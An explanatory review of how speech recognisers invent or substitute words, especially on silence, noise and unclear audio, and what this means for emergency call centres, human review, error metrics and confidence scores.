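CTC models and transducers can choose a blank at every time step, so they can more easily output no text. *The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared model families on 630 clips of silence, noise, everyday sounds and instrumental music.

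| Family | Recognisers tested | Clips with invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 8 | 74–100% |
| CTC | 5 | 11–61% |
| Transducer | 2 | 2% and 25% |

None of the CTC models or transducers produced any text for silence or room tone. Word error rate was a poor guide to how often models in this comparison invented words. On clean audiobooks, Canary-1B, an encoder-decoder, had an error rate of 1.4% and the better transducer had 1.7%, but Canary-1B invented words on 78% of the clips without speech, compared with 2% for the transducer.

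Rates of invented text are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the choice of sounds, the length of the clips and whether punctuation counts. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words on 62% of room-tone clips and 97% of music clips, and wrote at least a full stop on every clip. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for the same model in an earlier experiment.

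### Newer recognisers

Recognisers with language-model decoders also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25% of recordings that contained only noise, and FunASR for 29%. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes how some recognisers of this kind translate speech without being asked, follow spoken instructions instead of transcribing them, repeat themselves or drop most of what was said.

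*Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting invented text in only 0.014% of English test clips for Qwen3-ASR and three similar systems. Both results can be right, because ordinary test clips contain speech almost from start to finish. Zolkepli searched several collections for long repetitions and for words written where nobody was speaking. The search found such failures in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which contains uncut sound from online video, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which are cut to the speech. An emergency call in which the line stays open while the caller runs to another room is more like the uncut recordings.

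Unclear speech also causes recognisers to invent text. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators compare recordings of company earnings calls with transcripts from seven recognisers and mark any words that matched nothing in the sound. The share of clips with such words ranged from 21% for CrisperWhisper to 44% for Whisper large-v2. These rates are far higher than in normal use because the researchers chose 3,611 clips on which the recognisers disagreed strongly.

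Parakeet, a transducer, invented words in 34% of the clips, so transducers' good record on silence doesn't carry over to unclear speech. Ten stock phrases accounted for 83% of its inventions. For every recogniser, a language model graded more than a quarter of the inventions as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed what the speaker had said. Nobody reports checking those grades against human judgement.

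### What it costs to keep a recogniser quiet

The most promising remedy is to find the stretches of speech first and send only those to the recogniser. Borodin and colleagues tried this with Whisper turbo on 40 recordings with gaps in the speech. Invented words in the gaps fell from 62 to about 5 per minute, and the word error rate fell from 7.4% to 4.5%. Muting the gaps instead raised the number of invented words to 81 per minute.

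Engineers can also raise the score of the end-of-text symbol, so that the decoder stops more readily. On a smaller Whisper model, this cut invented words from 32.5 to 10.1 per minute of audio without speech, but raised dropped words from 1.6 to 17.6 per minute of speech. Borodin and colleagues combine the two in a cost:

cost = invented words per minute + k × dropped words per minute

The weight k accounts for how bad a dropped word is compared with an invented one, and how often each situation arises. The two settings are equally bad when 32.5 + 1.6k = 10.1 + 17.6k, which gives k = 1.4. The original recogniser is better when k is above 1.4. An emergency call centre might well choose a value that high, since a dropped word may be the only mention of a weapon.

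Retraining the end-of-text symbol almost eliminated invented text, but the recogniser then returned nothing for 43% of clips with noisy speech and 39% with accented speech, compared with 8% for clean speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports reducing invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80% without any loss of accuracy. A call centre should test a system modified to invent less text on noisy calls and accented speech before relying on it.

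Zolkepli trained Whisper large-v3 on data that included both silence and synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The model then wrote words on 2.4% of the room-tone clips, down from 61.9%, and correctly transcribed more of those phrases when someone really spoke them. But it still wrote words on nearly half of the real recordings without a voice.

A simpler method is to delete known hallucinations from the transcript, using a list like the one in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. This is risky on emergency calls because the phrases Barański and colleagues found most often include "yes" and "okay", which may be a caller's real answer to a question.

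### Wrong words that make sense

Ordinary substitutions can do as much harm as invented sentences. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley examined CrisperWhisper's transcripts of speech from 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. The error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were substitutions. The researchers judged whether each substituted word or phrase made sense in context, whether it changed the meaning and how much it sounded like the original.

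They found that 32.4% of the substitutions changed the meaning and still made sense, as when "gum" becomes "gun". Of these, 63.4% also sounded similar to what the speaker had said. By a rough calculation,

10.3 × 0.60 × 0.324 ≈ 2.0 per hundred words

The transcript of a ten-minute statement spoken at 150 words a minute would therefore contain about 30 plausible errors that change the meaning, and 19 of them would also sound right.

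The recordings were sociolinguistic interviews made in a quiet room with microphones worn at the neck, so recordings from a busy police station would probably produce more errors. But the speakers had regional accents, and the recogniser might make fewer errors with other speakers. The researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output. If all three missed any of its plausible errors, the true error rate is higher than 10.3%.

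### Does human review catch the errors?

Public bodies usually respond to such findings by requiring a person to check the transcript. That person can easily spot an error that makes no sense, but has no reason to question one that does. If the error also sounds like the original words, replaying the recording may seem to confirm it.

Psychologists call this effect priming. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, report an experiment in which a transcript led listeners to hear its words in unclear audio without noticing its influence. The listeners' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. The article concerns recordings played in court, where the safeguards depend on lawyers' and judges' confidence that they can hear the words.

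People also make different mistakes from some recognisers. In *Transcription in noise*, Harrington (2026) asked 135 untrained people to transcribe mock police interviews with added noise. When the noise was 3 dB stronger than the speech, they got about half the words right, and 73% of their errors were missing words. Added words made up 4 to 9% of their errors at every noise level, compared with 27% for Whisper large-v3 on Chicago police radio. The recordings differ, but a reviewer used to human transcripts may look for missing words and overlook a false sentence that the recogniser added.

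*Calm-Whisper* takes the more hopeful view that reviewers can recognise and remove most of the text a recogniser invents during speech. This is plausible when the invented text is a request to subscribe to a video channel, but less so when it is a mention of an injured worker in a rescue transcript.

Few studies measure how well people correct speech recognition transcripts. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups correcting live captions while watching a video lowered the average error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%, which left two-thirds of the errors. People with time to replay the audio would probably do better, but a dispatcher on a live call is under time pressure like the groups in the study. The study counted all errors together, so it doesn't show how many of the important ones the groups found.

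Researchers could measure that directly by planting known errors in accurate transcripts and asking police or call centre staff to check them against the audio. Some staff should write down the names, numbers and addresses they hear before seeing the transcript, to test whether this protects them from priming. The test should also cover summaries. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* notes that staff who use software to summarise meetings may check only the summary, where a wrong word from the transcript is even harder to trace.

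### Alternatives to word error rate

The most useful addition for emergency work is an error rate for key terms, which is the share of important spoken words that the recogniser gets wrong. If the key terms in the Kedzie transmission are "fourteen", "twelve" and "kedzie", the first transcript has a rate of 67% and the second has 0%. Someone has to choose the key terms, though, and small words are easy to leave out. For example, a list of names and numbers would miss the "not" in "I was not at home". Scoring should also count false key terms, such as an invented "gun".

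Other measures compare meaning. BERTScore, for example, uses a language model to turn words into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. Barański and colleagues tested how well several measures separate transcripts with invented text from the rest. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the best meaning-based score reached about 81%, but so did a count of wrong characters. Some transcripts with invented text had word error rates as low as 6.25%.

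Even with the correct transcript to compare against, GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, found 63% of the passages Whisper large-v3 invented, and only 30% of the passages it flagged were actually invented. The best detector used signals from Whisper's decoder and needed no correct transcript. It found 59% of the invented passages, and 54% of its flags were correct. Its flags might help decide which passages a person checks first, but an unflagged passage could still be wrong.

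### Confidence scores

Many recognisers give a confidence score for each word or passage. These scores are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the words scored at 90% confidence are correct. If only 70% are correct, the recogniser is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Domain mismatch can make a recogniser's confidence scores unreliable. When the recogniser on the noisy line turned "he has a knife" into "he has a wife", it rated "wife" six times as likely as "knife", a confidence of 6/7, or 86%. But if emergency callers say "knife" twice as often as "wife", the chance that "wife" is right is 25%. A warning set to appear when confidence is below 80% would not appear.

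In Indiana, messages of up to ten words were either clear routine phrases such as "10-4", which got high confidence scores, or static and unintelligible fragments, which got low ones. Longer messages tended to score higher. Filtering by confidence may therefore remove unintelligible fragments but let through a long message with a wrong house number. A call centre can test this by grouping the words in a sample of its own calls by confidence and counting how many in each group are correct, with a separate count for numbers and names.

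### Marking gaps and keeping the recording

A recogniser that could mark speech as unintelligible would warn the reader. CrisperWhisper wrote words for most of the passages that Harrington and colleagues could not make out, and skipped the rest without marking a gap. The Chicago researchers trained some recognisers to use an "unintelligible" mark, but the recognisers used it too often. In one version, eight of the ten most common confusions replaced an ordinary word, including "two" and "four", with the mark (*Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*). Word error rate counts such a replacement the same as a wrong digit, although a dispatcher who sees the mark knows to ask again.

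Keeping the audio beside the text lets people check disputed words later. But *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* found several errors in CrisperWhisper's word timings, so clicking on a word might play the wrong moment. The person checking should listen before reading, because reading the text first can influence what they hear. On a live call, the dispatcher can check the most important details more quickly by reading the address or unit number back to the speaker, as pilots do with a controller's instructions, and correcting any mistake before anyone sets off.
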